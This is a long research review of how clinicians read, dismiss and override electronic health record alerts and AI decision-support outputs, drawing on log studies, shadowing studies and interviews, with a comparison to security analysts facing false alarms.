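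Users who close an interruptive alert quickly can get back to work sooner, whereas a message in an inbox doesn't block their work. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, examined passive alerts that a Massachusetts medical group sent to primary care doctors in 2010 and 2011. Each alert gave information about new or risky drugs for an older patient who had just left hospital, and some recommended changing a drug or ordering a test.

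Amroze and colleagues could trace what the doctor did next for 616 alerts. After 208 of them (34%), the doctor went straight to that patient's record and spent a median of 64 seconds on the alert and the record together. The other 408 alerts stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds before the doctor moved on or stopped using the software. Those 15 seconds are about six times the hospital median at Duke, and long enough to read about 60 words.

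How often doctors went straight to the record depended on the alert's content. They did so after 28% of the alerts that only gave information, 47% of those that recommended a test and 55% of those that recommended a change of drug, though there were only 31 of the last kind. The number of messages waiting in the inbox did not significantly predict whether doctors went straight to the record.

The study shows that doctors who can choose when to open an alert will often keep it on screen long enough to read it. This is not enough to conclude that passive alerts get more attention. These doctors opened the messages when it suited them, half of them outside office hours, and unopened messages have no dwell time. The alerts also differed from Duke's in content, and two local physicians had spent four months removing the ones that called for no action.

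The two-thirds who didn't go straight to the record may not have ignored the alert. The doctor had taken some action in the patient's record by the end of the day after the alert was opened for 67% of all 799 alerts in the study. But Amroze and colleagues counted opening any part of the record as an action, which a doctor might well do anyway for a patient who has just come home from hospital.

### Less than a minute a month

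At Duke, the median provider saw 12 of the timed alerts a month. Providers spent a median of 49 seconds a month on the hospital alerts and 28 seconds on the outpatient alerts. Elias and colleagues concluded that the time alerts take is unlikely to be the cause of alert fatigue, and that interruption and distraction are more plausible causes.

The burden was spread very unevenly across providers. The total of 5,786 minutes a month gives a mean of about 2 minutes 45 seconds per provider, well above either median. The busiest 5% of providers saw 41% of all alerts, averaging 169 each a month, and spent about 13 minutes a month on them. The totals exclude drug-interaction alerts and any time providers needed to resume the interrupted task.

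These totals understate how long alerts would take to read carefully, because people close most of them within a few seconds. The extra time would be small, however. At 7.5 seconds each, enough for 30 words, reading 12 alerts in full would take 90 seconds a month. For the busiest 5%, it would take about 21 minutes, eight more than they already spent.

This makes it hard to explain quick dismissals by reading time alone. The interruption doesn't explain them well either, because the alert breaks the provider's concentration whether or not they read it. In the earlier rule, c is only the few extra seconds of reading, so habit and a low p, the expectation that reading won't change anything, are better explanations. Time pressure could still matter at particular moments, since a monthly total combines crowded clinics with quiet afternoons.

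These seconds can add up to many hours across an institution. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, evidently citing the Duke data, reports that providers spend about 71 hours a month on hospital alerts. Elias and colleagues give 3,524 minutes, or 59 hours. The 71-hour figure matches the 96 hours for both settings multiplied by 73.6%, the hospitals' share of all alerts. That calculation ignores the shorter dwell times in hospitals.

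Closing an alert quickly doesn't always save time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that providers who postponed an interruptive alert about smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the postponed alert came back.

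## Override rates and the effect of alert volume

Researchers report override rates more often than dwell times, because a prescribing system normally stores whether the user went ahead with the order. The rates have been high for at least twenty years. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reported a range of 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies.

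Two later reviews covered only drug interaction alerts and found different average override rates. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The 2024 review attributes practically all of the variation between its studies to real differences rather than chance, so neither average describes a typical hospital.

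Override rates depend heavily on which alerts a hospital switches on. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that the software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered on the wards and 38 per 100 for outpatients. Users overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts. An alert's effect also depends on its severity level. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), 0.99% of "reminder" alerts stopped a prescription, compared with 54.2% of "warning" alerts.

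### Seven months at Johns Hopkins Bayview

*Factors Associated With Medication Warning Acceptance for Hospitalized Adults* (Knight, Falade and colleagues, 2015) covers a 400-bed teaching hospital in Baltimore from October 2009 to April 2010. Staff placed 259,656 drug orders for adults outside intensive care, and 45,835 of those orders set off at least one warning. The analysis uses 40,391 orders with exactly one warning, so that each response could be matched to one type of warning. Staff accepted 1,554 of these warnings (4%) by erasing the order, and overrode the rest.

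For a drug interaction, the warning screen named only the category of the drug being ordered and the category it might interact with. The prescriber had to press a "details" button to see which of the patient's drugs was involved, how severe the interaction was and what might happen. Warnings for severe and intermediate interactions looked the same.

Staff accepted 1.3% of interaction warnings, compared with 5.5% of duplicate-order warnings and 10% of allergy warnings. Knight and colleagues did not record clicks on the details button, so the low acceptance rate for interaction warnings could reflect prescribers who opened the details and disagreed, or who never found out which drugs the warning was about.

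Overriding many of the duplicate warnings was probably justified. The software issued one whenever the patient had received the same drug by any route in the past 24 hours, so switching a patient from injections to tablets would trigger one. Injectable hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, set off more warnings than any other drug, and about three-quarters of its 2,133 warnings were for duplicates.

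Staff accepted warnings least often for the drugs that produced the most of them. The acceptance rate was 1.9% for the seven drugs with the most warnings and 7.0% for the 394 drugs with the fewest. After adjustment for the patient, the prescriber and the type of warning, the odds of acceptance were still about four times as high for the drugs with the fewest warnings. The adjustment did not include how often the warnings were right, so the result does not establish that alert fatigue caused the difference. Staff accepted 2.4% of warnings for drugs on a national list of high-risk medicines, compared with 4.5% for other drugs. Knight and colleagues suspect that the most dangerous drugs have extra warnings of poor quality.

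Acceptance also varied with seniority. Residents (doctors still in training) received more than half of the warnings and accepted 3.1% of them, while attending physicians accepted 6.8% of theirs.

### When an override is the right answer

*Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records* (McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues, 2020) points out that an override may follow careful thought or none, but the log entry is the same in both cases.

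The override rate also doesn't show whether users accepted the right alerts. Suppose a system shows 100 alerts with a positive predictive value of 5%, so five are correct. If users accept five alerts and override the other 95, the override rate is 95% whether or not the five they accepted were the correct ones.

| Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Correct alerts overridden | Share of overrides that were right |
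|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 95.8% |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 94.7% |

The override rate is 95% in every row, even though users respond correctly to every alert in the first. In the last row, the alerts only do harm, because users let five dangerous orders through and stop five sound ones. A user who accepted five alerts at random would miss all five correct ones about 77% of the time.

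The last column also barely changes, because even in the worst case 90 of the 95 overrides concern false alerts. A hospital could find that 95% of its overrides were right even if its users ignored every correct alert. Reviewers have to count how many of the correct alerts users heeded to tell the rows apart.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices used a set of alerts screened to reduce unimportant warnings, and providers accepted 40%. Reviewers checked eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Of the rest, 28.5% put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 21.5% at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The 68.2% may not hold for providers who overrode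 less often.

It may not hold for other reviewers either. Poly and colleagues list another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, in which reviewers judged only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. Across all the studies in their table, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 84% for interaction alerts and from 83% to 100% for allergy alerts. The ranges in their summary are wider than those in the table. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similar spread, with between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides being inappropriate.

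Part of the spread comes from differences in each team's standard. According to Poly and colleagues, reviewers usually wrote criteria for each type of alert, then checked the prescriber's stated reason against the guidelines and the patient's chart. Two reviewers on the same team nearly always agreed, but this shows only that they applied their own criteria consistently. Another team may have been stricter about when to accept "will monitor" as a reason.

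Some overrides are appropriate because the alert itself is inaccurate. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, most of them high-severity, and found errors or outdated claims in 17.3%. In 28 cases, the software warned of a potassium overload because of a product that contained very little potassium. Other alerts are correct but appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert about unchecked home medicines that fired if a physician entered the checking process before the pharmacist had finished.

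Overrides can also closely follow the facts of the case. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 96% when the patient had not. They accepted 70% for patients with the slowest breakdown and 61% for those with a milder form. These prescribers were evidently telling cases apart, although a doctor who remembers that a patient has taken the drug safely for years can do so without the alert rationale.

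### The reasons users enter

Many systems ask users for a reason before letting them override an alert. Poly and colleagues found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Both can be sound, but they suit almost any drug alert, so a user who has not read the text can still give a plausible reason. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that such answers offer limited insight into alert fatigue.

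Prescribers often give no reason for an override. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a summary of a 2007 study at US Veterans Affairs medical centres, reports that 53% of providers gave no clinical justification for overriding alerts about critical interactions. At the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. The lists of reasons that Poly and colleagues compiled include "other" with nothing typed after it.

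A blank field or a single full stop shows that the user did not want to write an explanation, but it is weak evidence of whether they read the alert. Users reach the field after any reading is done, and someone who read the alert and found it irrelevant has as much reason to skip the explanation as someone who did not read the alert.

A specific override reason is better evidence that the prescriber read the alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, some prescribers wrote that the interaction was unlikely because of the route of administration, or that the patient did not have the recorded allergy and they would delete the entry. To type such a reason, a prescriber must know which drug or allergy the alert concerned. Selecting the same reason from a menu is weaker evidence.

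### Sepsis warnings

Comparable figures for machine-learning alerts are scarce, and dismissal rates from sepsis deployments reported in 2025 or 2026 are especially hard to find. In *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight groups of algorithms that hospitals had put into use and found response rates for only three. Clinicians responded to 89% of alerts from a Johns Hopkins system, 77% to 84% from one at the Mayo Clinic and 100% from one in Brazil.

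These rates can't be compared with the 4% at Bayview, because a clinician can respond to a sepsis warning by assessing the patient and deciding that nothing is wrong, whereas accepting a warning at Bayview meant erasing an order. Hospitals with poor response rates may also have been less likely to publish them.

Clinicians responded to at least 77% of the Mayo system's sepsis alerts, even though its specificity fell from 96% before deployment to 80% afterwards. This means that false alarms rose from 4 to 20 per 100 patients without sepsis. Clinicians also gave the recommended bundle of treatments more often, but deaths did not fall significantly.

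Van der Vegt and colleagues also collected reports of why clinicians dismissed alerts. The main reason was that they saw no signs that the patient was getting worse. In two of the groups, clinicians complained that the alert came after they already suspected sepsis. When a tool aims to predict sepsis before it is visible, clinicians can't tell whether an alert is false just by examining the patient. An explanation panel should therefore be more useful here than in a drug alert, where the doctor often already knows the reason. The response rates don't measure whether anyone looked at the explanation.

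### Too many alerts, the same alert again, or too many false ones

Alert fatigue has at least three possible causes: too many alerts in total, too many repeats of the same alert, and too small a share of correct alerts. The remedies differ, since stopping repeats may not change the share of correct alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) made the most useful attempt to separate them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres around New York. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, a rate too low to fall much further, so most of the findings are based on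 the reminders.

Ancker and colleagues detected no relationship between clinicians' workload, measured by patients and visits per year, and the share of reminders they accepted. But yearly totals, like the monthly totals at Duke, can hide time pressure at particular moments, and the study had no data on interruptions or on the time available for each visit.

With each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% if each visit had one more.

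A drop of about that size can occur without fatigue. Clinicians in the study typically received about three reminders per visit. Suppose a doctor has time to act on only one reminder per visit and always does. The acceptance rate is then 33% with three reminders and 25% with four, a relative fall of 25%. The doctor is still doing as much as before, and may be reading every reminder to choose which one to act on.

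Other results suggest that the total number of alerts is not the main cause of overrides. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, whereas a general overload would lead them to accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that sicker patients explain this result. They also note that the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

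In *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital*, Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017) analysed 562,799 alerts from 2013 and 2014 at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. They expected prescribers to change or cancel fewer orders on days with more alerts, but found no simple decline. The response rate peaked at 38%, on days when a prescriber saw 49 alerts. That peak is unadjusted and may be partly an artefact, because the software could count one cancellation as a response to every alert shown at the same time, and large batches are more likely on days with many alerts.

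The evidence on repetition is stronger. About a quarter of the reminders in New York were repeats for the same clinician and the same patient within a year. Acceptance was 10% lower, in relative terms, for each additional five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeats. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, and 51.9% when they had accepted it.

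This pattern fits the cost-benefit rule even if habit plays no part, because a patient who refused a flu vaccine in October will probably refuse it again in November.

Ancker and colleagues tested whether people grow tired of an alert as they see it again with different patients. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six newly introduced reminders, the one for flu vaccination. A decline is natural there because patients who come late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of the gene-based painkiller alerts was also fairly steady, at between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024. In Cincinnati, residents' response stayed roughly constant over their training.

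The main contrary evidence is a randomised study by Embi and Leonard (2012), which Ancker and colleagues cite. Doctors' response rate to alerts prompting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues also quote a decline of about 2.7% a week, but that would have reduced the rate from 50% to about 19% over the same period. The two end points imply a relative decline of about 1% a week.

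The decline may be explained by how recruitment alerts differ from drug alerts. Responding to a recruitment alert is a favour to researchers, and a doctor may have approached the most suitable patients in the first few weeks. Randomisation alone doesn't remove this problem. To show that exposure caused the decline, a study would need to compare, in the same week, doctors who had seen the alert for months with doctors seeing it for the first time.

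False alerts are the least tested of the three causes, because someone has to judge each alert by hand. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to judge this way, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts and couldn't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of low accuracy. They cite one chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of simultaneous noncritical alerts. But in the experiment by Baysari and colleagues, the relevance of earlier alerts made no difference to how students handled later ones.

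On balance, repetition of alerts for the same patient seems to explain overrides better than the total number of alerts does. Low accuracy remains a plausible cause, particularly because it would also explain why the most common warnings at Bayview did so badly, but few studies have measured accuracy well enough to tell.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

If unhelpful alerts make people ignore useful ones, removing them should raise the acceptance of those that remain. This is hard to test because removing unhelpful alerts raises the overall acceptance rate even if nobody changes their behaviour.

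At a children's hospital studied by Simpao and colleagues (2014), the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose that pharmacists had overridden 93 of 100 alerts and accepted seven. If the hospital then removed 50 alerts that they always overrode, the same seven acceptances out of 50 would give an override rate of 86%. This change would be welcome because it would save 50 interruptions, but the lower rate is not evidence that pharmacists paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

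A smaller cut in alerts barely changed the override rate. McGreevey and colleagues describe a health system that silenced the alerts for 18 pairs of drugs. The rate of interaction alerts fell by 10.3%, but users still overrode 96.7%. If users had never accepted the silenced alerts, removing them would by itself lower the override rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. The result therefore gives little sign that users paid more attention to the remaining alerts. The 2024 meta-analysis likewise found high override rates after adjustments that had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

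Hospitals also have to decide which alerts to remove. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to search for candidates for removal among 2,991,823 alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2019 and 2020. They trained models to predict whether a user would accept an alert, then turned the predictions into readable rules. These explanations were for the staff who maintain the alerts rather than the clinicians who receive them.

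The models produced 1,727 candidate rules. One was that users seldom accepted a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy if the patient was on the postpartum ward, which makes sense because those patients have already given birth. Liu and colleagues counted 96 rules as helpful, 76 because they fully or partly matched changes Vanderbilt had already made and 20 because clinicians approved them. Together these 96 rules would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3%. More than nine-tenths of that reduction came from two alerts, one about confirming that a patient had reached a bed and the other about incomplete lists of home medicines.

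Liu and colleagues predict an average relative rise of 16.9% in each alert's acceptance rate, but as before, the rise comes from showing fewer alerts. For the bed alert, acceptance would rise from 25% to 38% because the number of alerts would fall by a third while the number of acceptances stayed the same. Across all alerts in the study, acceptance would rise from 12.3% to at most about 13.6%.

Vanderbilt ran a six-month alert clean-up with 28 clinicians in 2020 and held monthly reviews of poorly accepted alerts. From March to June 2023, the overall acceptance rate was 12.2%, practically the same as in 2019 and 2020. The set of alerts had changed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that the clean-up restored users' attention.

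Rejected alerts can still be useful. One of the rules would have switched off an alert about suicidal patients for a department whose staff seldom accepted it, but the clinicians whom Liu and colleagues consulted rejected the idea and suggested retraining the staff instead. A model that learns only from acceptances can't distinguish an unhelpful alert from a useful one that staff habitually dismiss. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) describes a related difficulty with switching off interaction alerts across a whole hospital. Physicians differed in what they knew about the drugs, and wards differed in how routinely they monitored patients, so an alert that was superfluous on one ward could be needed on another.

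### Acceptance without a measure of reading

None of these studies of overrides or alert removal measured both whether users read the alerts and whether they accepted them. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues noted a lack of studies on the thinking behind overrides. Later studies used larger logs but still mostly recorded the final click to accept or override.

Bayview's warnings had a details button, and the alerts in Cincinnati contained links to explanations of why each one had fired. If a hospital logged clicks on these alongside the response to each alert, it could compare how often people overrode alerts when they had opened the explanation and when they had not.

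The nearest thing to a test of whether people read alerts comes from outside decision support. In a randomised trial cited by Ancker and colleagues, Baseman and colleagues (2013) sent public health messages by email, fax or text and later asked recipients what the messages had contained. The odds of recalling the content dropped by 41% for each additional message per week. Recipients may have read the messages and then confused or forgotten them, so poor recall does not prove non-use.

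## What observers saw at the point of use

A log can record that a doctor clicked "continue", but not that the doctor was typing an order someone else had chosen while three colleagues waited. In shadowing studies, researchers stand beside people at work and write down what happens. They can see who is at the screen, what else is competing for that person's attention, and whether the person seems to look at the text. They can also record both whether a person appears to read an alert and how they respond to it, which the override studies did not do. Interviews add what people remember thinking, which may differ from what they thought at the time. Both methods are slow, so these studies cover dozens of alerts, while the logs covered millions.

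### One doctor decides and another types

On a ward round, a team of doctors goes from patient to patient, and the senior doctor usually decides on the treatment. For *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) sent an investigator on rounds with 46 doctors in 14 specialty teams and interviewed 16 of the prescribers. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade-press report that quotes the paper at length, the teams entered 96 medication orders, and 48% of the medications triggered at least one alert. Prescribers read 17% of the alerts.

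Senior doctors strongly influenced prescribing decisions but rarely used the prescribing system. Junior doctors entered the orders, and the investigator occasionally saw a senior doctor call them out from the bedside to a junior at a computer in the hallway. The juniors nearly always ignored the alerts and never mentioned them to anyone else on the round. The alert rationale therefore reached only the junior doctor, who had not chosen the drug.

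A junior doctor in that hallway has little to gain from reading the alert. If it describes a real danger, the junior has to interrupt a senior colleague, in front of the team, to question a decision they have just made. Under the cost-benefit rule, this social discomfort counts against reading, along with the few seconds it takes, and lowers the chance that reading will change anything. The senior doctor could change the order at once but never sees the alert. Clearer wording would do little to solve this problem.

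The quoted passage puts "read" in quotation marks, and some caution is sensible because a shadower has to infer reading from outward signs, such as where the doctor is looking and how long the box stays open. The shadower may think that a doctor who recognised an alert at a glance ignored it, or that a doctor who stared at the box while listening to a colleague read it.

The counts are also small, with only about 46 orders triggering alerts. If each had triggered only one, the 17% would represent about eight alerts, and six more would have raised the share to 30%. All the teams worked at one site.

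### The same task in the evening

Baysari and colleagues suspected that junior doctors would read more alerts when no senior doctors were present. Jaensch, Baysari and colleagues (2013) provide a partial test in *Junior doctors' prescribing work after-hours and the impact of computerized decision support*. They shadowed 12 junior doctors at a 350-bed teaching hospital in Sydney for 65 hours, between 4:30 and 10:30 p.m. The doctors read 78% of the 113 alerts the software showed.

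The doctors changed an order after only six alerts. Even if they had read all six, they read about 82 others and left the order unchanged. An override log would not distinguish those 82 from the roughly 25 that nobody read. Some of the 82 may still have been useful. In their 2020 paper on alert frequency, Baysari and colleagues cite an observational study in which prescribers overrode alerts but then discussed the information with their patients.

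The evening results complicate the explanation that doctors skip alerts because they are typing someone else's decisions. The emergency department still used paper charts, and junior doctors copied 78.4% of the 306 orders from those charts into the system. They were again typing other people's decisions, yet they read a similar share of alerts when copying as when making their own prescribing decisions. Typing for someone else is evidently not enough to stop a doctor reading alerts. A ward round also has a faster pace, a senior colleague within earshot and a team that wants to move on, and any of these could matter.

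The doctors' role did make a difference when reading took more effort. They consulted online reference material three times more often when making the decision themselves than when copying someone else's. Reference material, like an explanation panel, has to be opened, so having one person decide and another type may reduce the use of panels more than the reading of alerts.

The 17% and the 78% come from separate studies, and their observers may have counted different things as reading. People may also read more carefully when someone is watching, and this effect could be stronger in the evening, when the observer follows one doctor, than on a round, where the observer is one more person in a group. But this effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

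*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018) made the comparison within a single English hospital. Observers followed 18 staff over 15 days and recorded 119 alerts, which concerned either a review of antibiotics or the prevention of blood clots. Staff were significantly more likely to override alerts during ward rounds than at other times. The number of alerts probably doesn't explain this, because the observers saw about 1.4 an hour on rounds and 1.2 an hour otherwise. The difference in overrides was clear for the blood-clot alerts but not for the antibiotic alerts. On one of the wards, senior doctors led the round and junior doctors entered their decisions, as in the 2011 study. The 2018 study compared overrides rather than whether staff read the alerts, so they may have read just as many on rounds and acted on fewer.

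Newton and colleagues interviewed junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. Some said they clicked through alerts automatically when they had little say in the decision. One explained, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". The interviewees also said that busy periods such as ward rounds could cause alert fatigue even in people not usually affected.

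But the interviewees also reported more fatigue on after-hours shifts, because they had to cover several wards at once. This fits poorly with the high rate of reading that Jaensch and colleagues observed in the evening. The observed shifts ended at 10:30, while some interviewees were describing late nights, so the observations and interviews may cover different hours. People who feel tired of alerts may also still read most of them.

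### Habit and the rewards of overriding

*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017), a later paper from the research group that ran the ward-round study, proposes that overriding is a habit. The paper considers it unlikely that users with too many alerts read them and judge them irrelevant. It suggests that, over time, cues in the surroundings come to trigger the override, which users then repeat automatically and with limited conscious intention. This theory is based on the group's earlier research.

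Several of the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed said they recognised alerts from a title, a keyword or a colour, and some cancelled them without taking in more than the type. One had read a particular alert the first time but later remembered only that it was not relevant, and had forgotten which drugs it named. Others said they had started paying attention again after making a mistake or changing roles, but slipped back when nothing went wrong for a while.

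The cost-benefit account can also explain this sequence. After a mistake, a doctor thinks reading is more likely to matter, but that belief weakens over months without another mistake.

The two accounts can also be combined. Baysari and colleagues suggested that the students in their 2020 experiment, who got no feedback, came to find overriding alerts the more rewarding response. Repetition could then make overriding a habit. Hospital doctors are in a similar position because they seldom receive feedback on their prescribing, and even less on how they respond to alerts.

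The large gap between the two shadowing studies is evidence that the appearance of the box is not the only trigger for skipping alerts. If it were, junior doctors should skip them as readily at eight in the evening as on the morning round. The 2017 proposal could still be right, because it refers to cues in the environment, and a ward round could be one of those cues. An observer could test this by comparing how the same doctor responds to the same alert, on the same round, when the senior doctor is present and when the senior doctor has been called away.

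*A qualitative analysis of prescription activity and alert usage* reports that physicians on ward rounds at the University Hospitals of Geneva valued alerts as a kind of "insurance" for drugs they did not routinely use, and ignored alerts about drugs they prescribed often. This pattern could come from a separate habit for each familiar alert, or from a sensible judgement about where there was something to learn, but not from a habit of dismissing every alert. The alerts did not block the screen, so the physicians could ignore them without dismissing them.

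### Two to four minutes per patient

The field study with the heaviest caseload looked at Brilliant Doctor, an AI diagnostic tool that clinics in Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing, began using in early 2019. For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues contacted all 18 local clinics that summer, and six let them in. They observed for ten days, four to six hours a day, and interviewed 22 clinicians.

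Brilliant Doctor opened in a window beside the patient's record and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. In one example, it put the chance of a heart attack at 54.44% and highlighted the symptom that had led to the suggestion, so a doctor could see part of the reason without a further click.

Doctors could let the tool pick up whatever they typed into the record, or click through about 50 screening questions, which took at least ten minutes. One participant said that a doctor in these clinics typically saw 75 patients a day, which would take 12.5 hours at ten minutes each. Actual visits lasted about two to four minutes. Several patients often crowded into the room at once and interrupted with questions of their own.

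To keep up, doctors typed a patient's symptoms while the patient was still talking, and they had already made the diagnosis by the time they finished. Advice that depends on those symptoms could hardly arrive before the decision. The doctors rarely used the tool, and when its window contained a long list of alerts, such as cautions about particular medicines, they did not read them.

Doctors also had reasons besides the short visits to ignore the tool. Participants said that about 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or a referral to a larger hospital. Neither usually required a detailed diagnosis, so a list of possible diagnoses would have been little help with a repeat prescription even in a longer visit. The tool also recommended tests that the clinics could not perform, such as CT scans, and medicines that their pharmacies did not stock.

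Some clinicians did not know that certain features existed, including one that showed similar cases from leading hospitals. Most said they had received very little training. The tool marked some medicines "critically forbidden" and others as requiring caution, but clinicians said it did not explain well enough why, or how serious the danger was. Wang and colleagues give good evidence that the tool did not fit the work, but they did not compare busy days with quiet ones, so their study cannot show how much of the non-use was due to lack of time.

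### A sepsis score with a hidden explanation

Clinicians also ignored a widely used sepsis score, for reasons largely unrelated to how long an explanation takes to read. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis module in Epic, a commercial health record system. The interviews took place by video call and averaged 35 minutes. The researchers did not watch the clinicians work, so the findings are evidence of what the clinicians remembered and believed.

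The module has an explanation panel that gives the percentage each factor contributes to the score. Only one of the six clinicians knew about it, because it was too deep in the interface.

Four of the six clinicians complained that the score was hard to interpret, and three of those four did not know that the panel existed. They wanted reasons, and the software already provided some. A usage log would have shown that these clinicians never opened the explanation, and a manager could easily have concluded that they were not interested in it.

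Zhang and colleagues suspect that even if the panel were moved to the top level, clinicians would still overlook it among all the other numbers on the screen. The score also had problems that no explanation could fix. One emergency physician said that it typically came three to four hours after the doctors' own diagnoses, and that an alert could appear when treatment had already begun. By then, a list of factors could only confirm what the doctor knew. The same physician estimated that emergency doctors already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour. Another said that most colleagues ignored the score because it had not helped with what they did next.

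Zhang and colleagues recruited the six clinicians through their own contacts and people those contacts recommended, so one in six is not a reliable estimate of awareness among Epic's users. They also went on to design a replacement for the module, which gave them a reason to look for its faults. Even so, people can say more accurately whether they have heard of a panel than how often they read it.

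### Security analysts and false alarms

An alert usually interrupts a nurse or doctor who is doing something else. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's computer networks, investigate alarms as a main part of their job, so they should have more reason than clinicians to look at an explanation. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, drawn from seven centres.

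In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and only two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how many alarms were false.

The interviewees distinguished between two kinds of unhelpful alarm. A false alarm occurs when there has been no real security event. A "benign trigger" is a correct alarm about something the organisation has chosen to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. In the second case, the explanation "vulnerable Java version found" would be accurate but would not help the analyst, who needs to know whether the organisation already tolerates that version on that machine. The interviewees said that alarms often lacked this context, and they also complained of "black-box" alarms that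 did not explain well enough why they had fired.

These analysts asked for better explanations, but their working conditions could discourage them from reading any. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some centres judged analysts partly by the number of cases they closed. An analyst there who spends five minutes reading an explanation may make a better decision but look less productive. Their own study did not record how often analysts opened alarm details. Most interviews took place away from the operations floor, and senior staff had arranged them, which may have made some analysts reluctant to admit to shortcuts.

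A security alarm can also go unheeded when one team examines it and another has to act. In the 2013 attack on Target, an American retailer, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' software. Unlike the junior doctors on the ward rounds, who had not passed on their alerts, the company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues, who recount the attack, suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

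### When staff looked for reasons

Some of the clinicians who skipped explanations in one situation looked for them in another. In rural China, many participants said they often checked their own diagnoses against the tool's suggestions and would investigate further if the two differed. This fits Gregor and Benbasat's conclusion that explanations matter to users when something in the output looks wrong.

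These accounts are hard to reconcile with the finding that clinicians rarely used the tool. The clinicians may have checked its suggestions mainly in the minority of visits that raised a real diagnostic question, or they may have overstated how diligent they were.

Wang and colleagues also found that some clinicians willingly used other parts of the tool. One looked up similar cases when faced with a rare condition, and also read them for self-education when no patients were waiting. Another said that staff used the built-in search engine "very often" to look up medicines because it was quicker than their previous spreadsheet. In each case the clinician already had a question, and either the tool offered a quick answer or the clinician had time to read.

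Doctors' attention to alerts also seems to depend on the stakes and on who is responsible. Some of the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed paid closer attention to alerts about unstable patients, though others said the number of alerts for complicated patients made them more tired. One was grateful for alerts about discharge medicines, because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible for it. Alerts sent to a whole team received less attention, since each member could assume someone else would deal with them.

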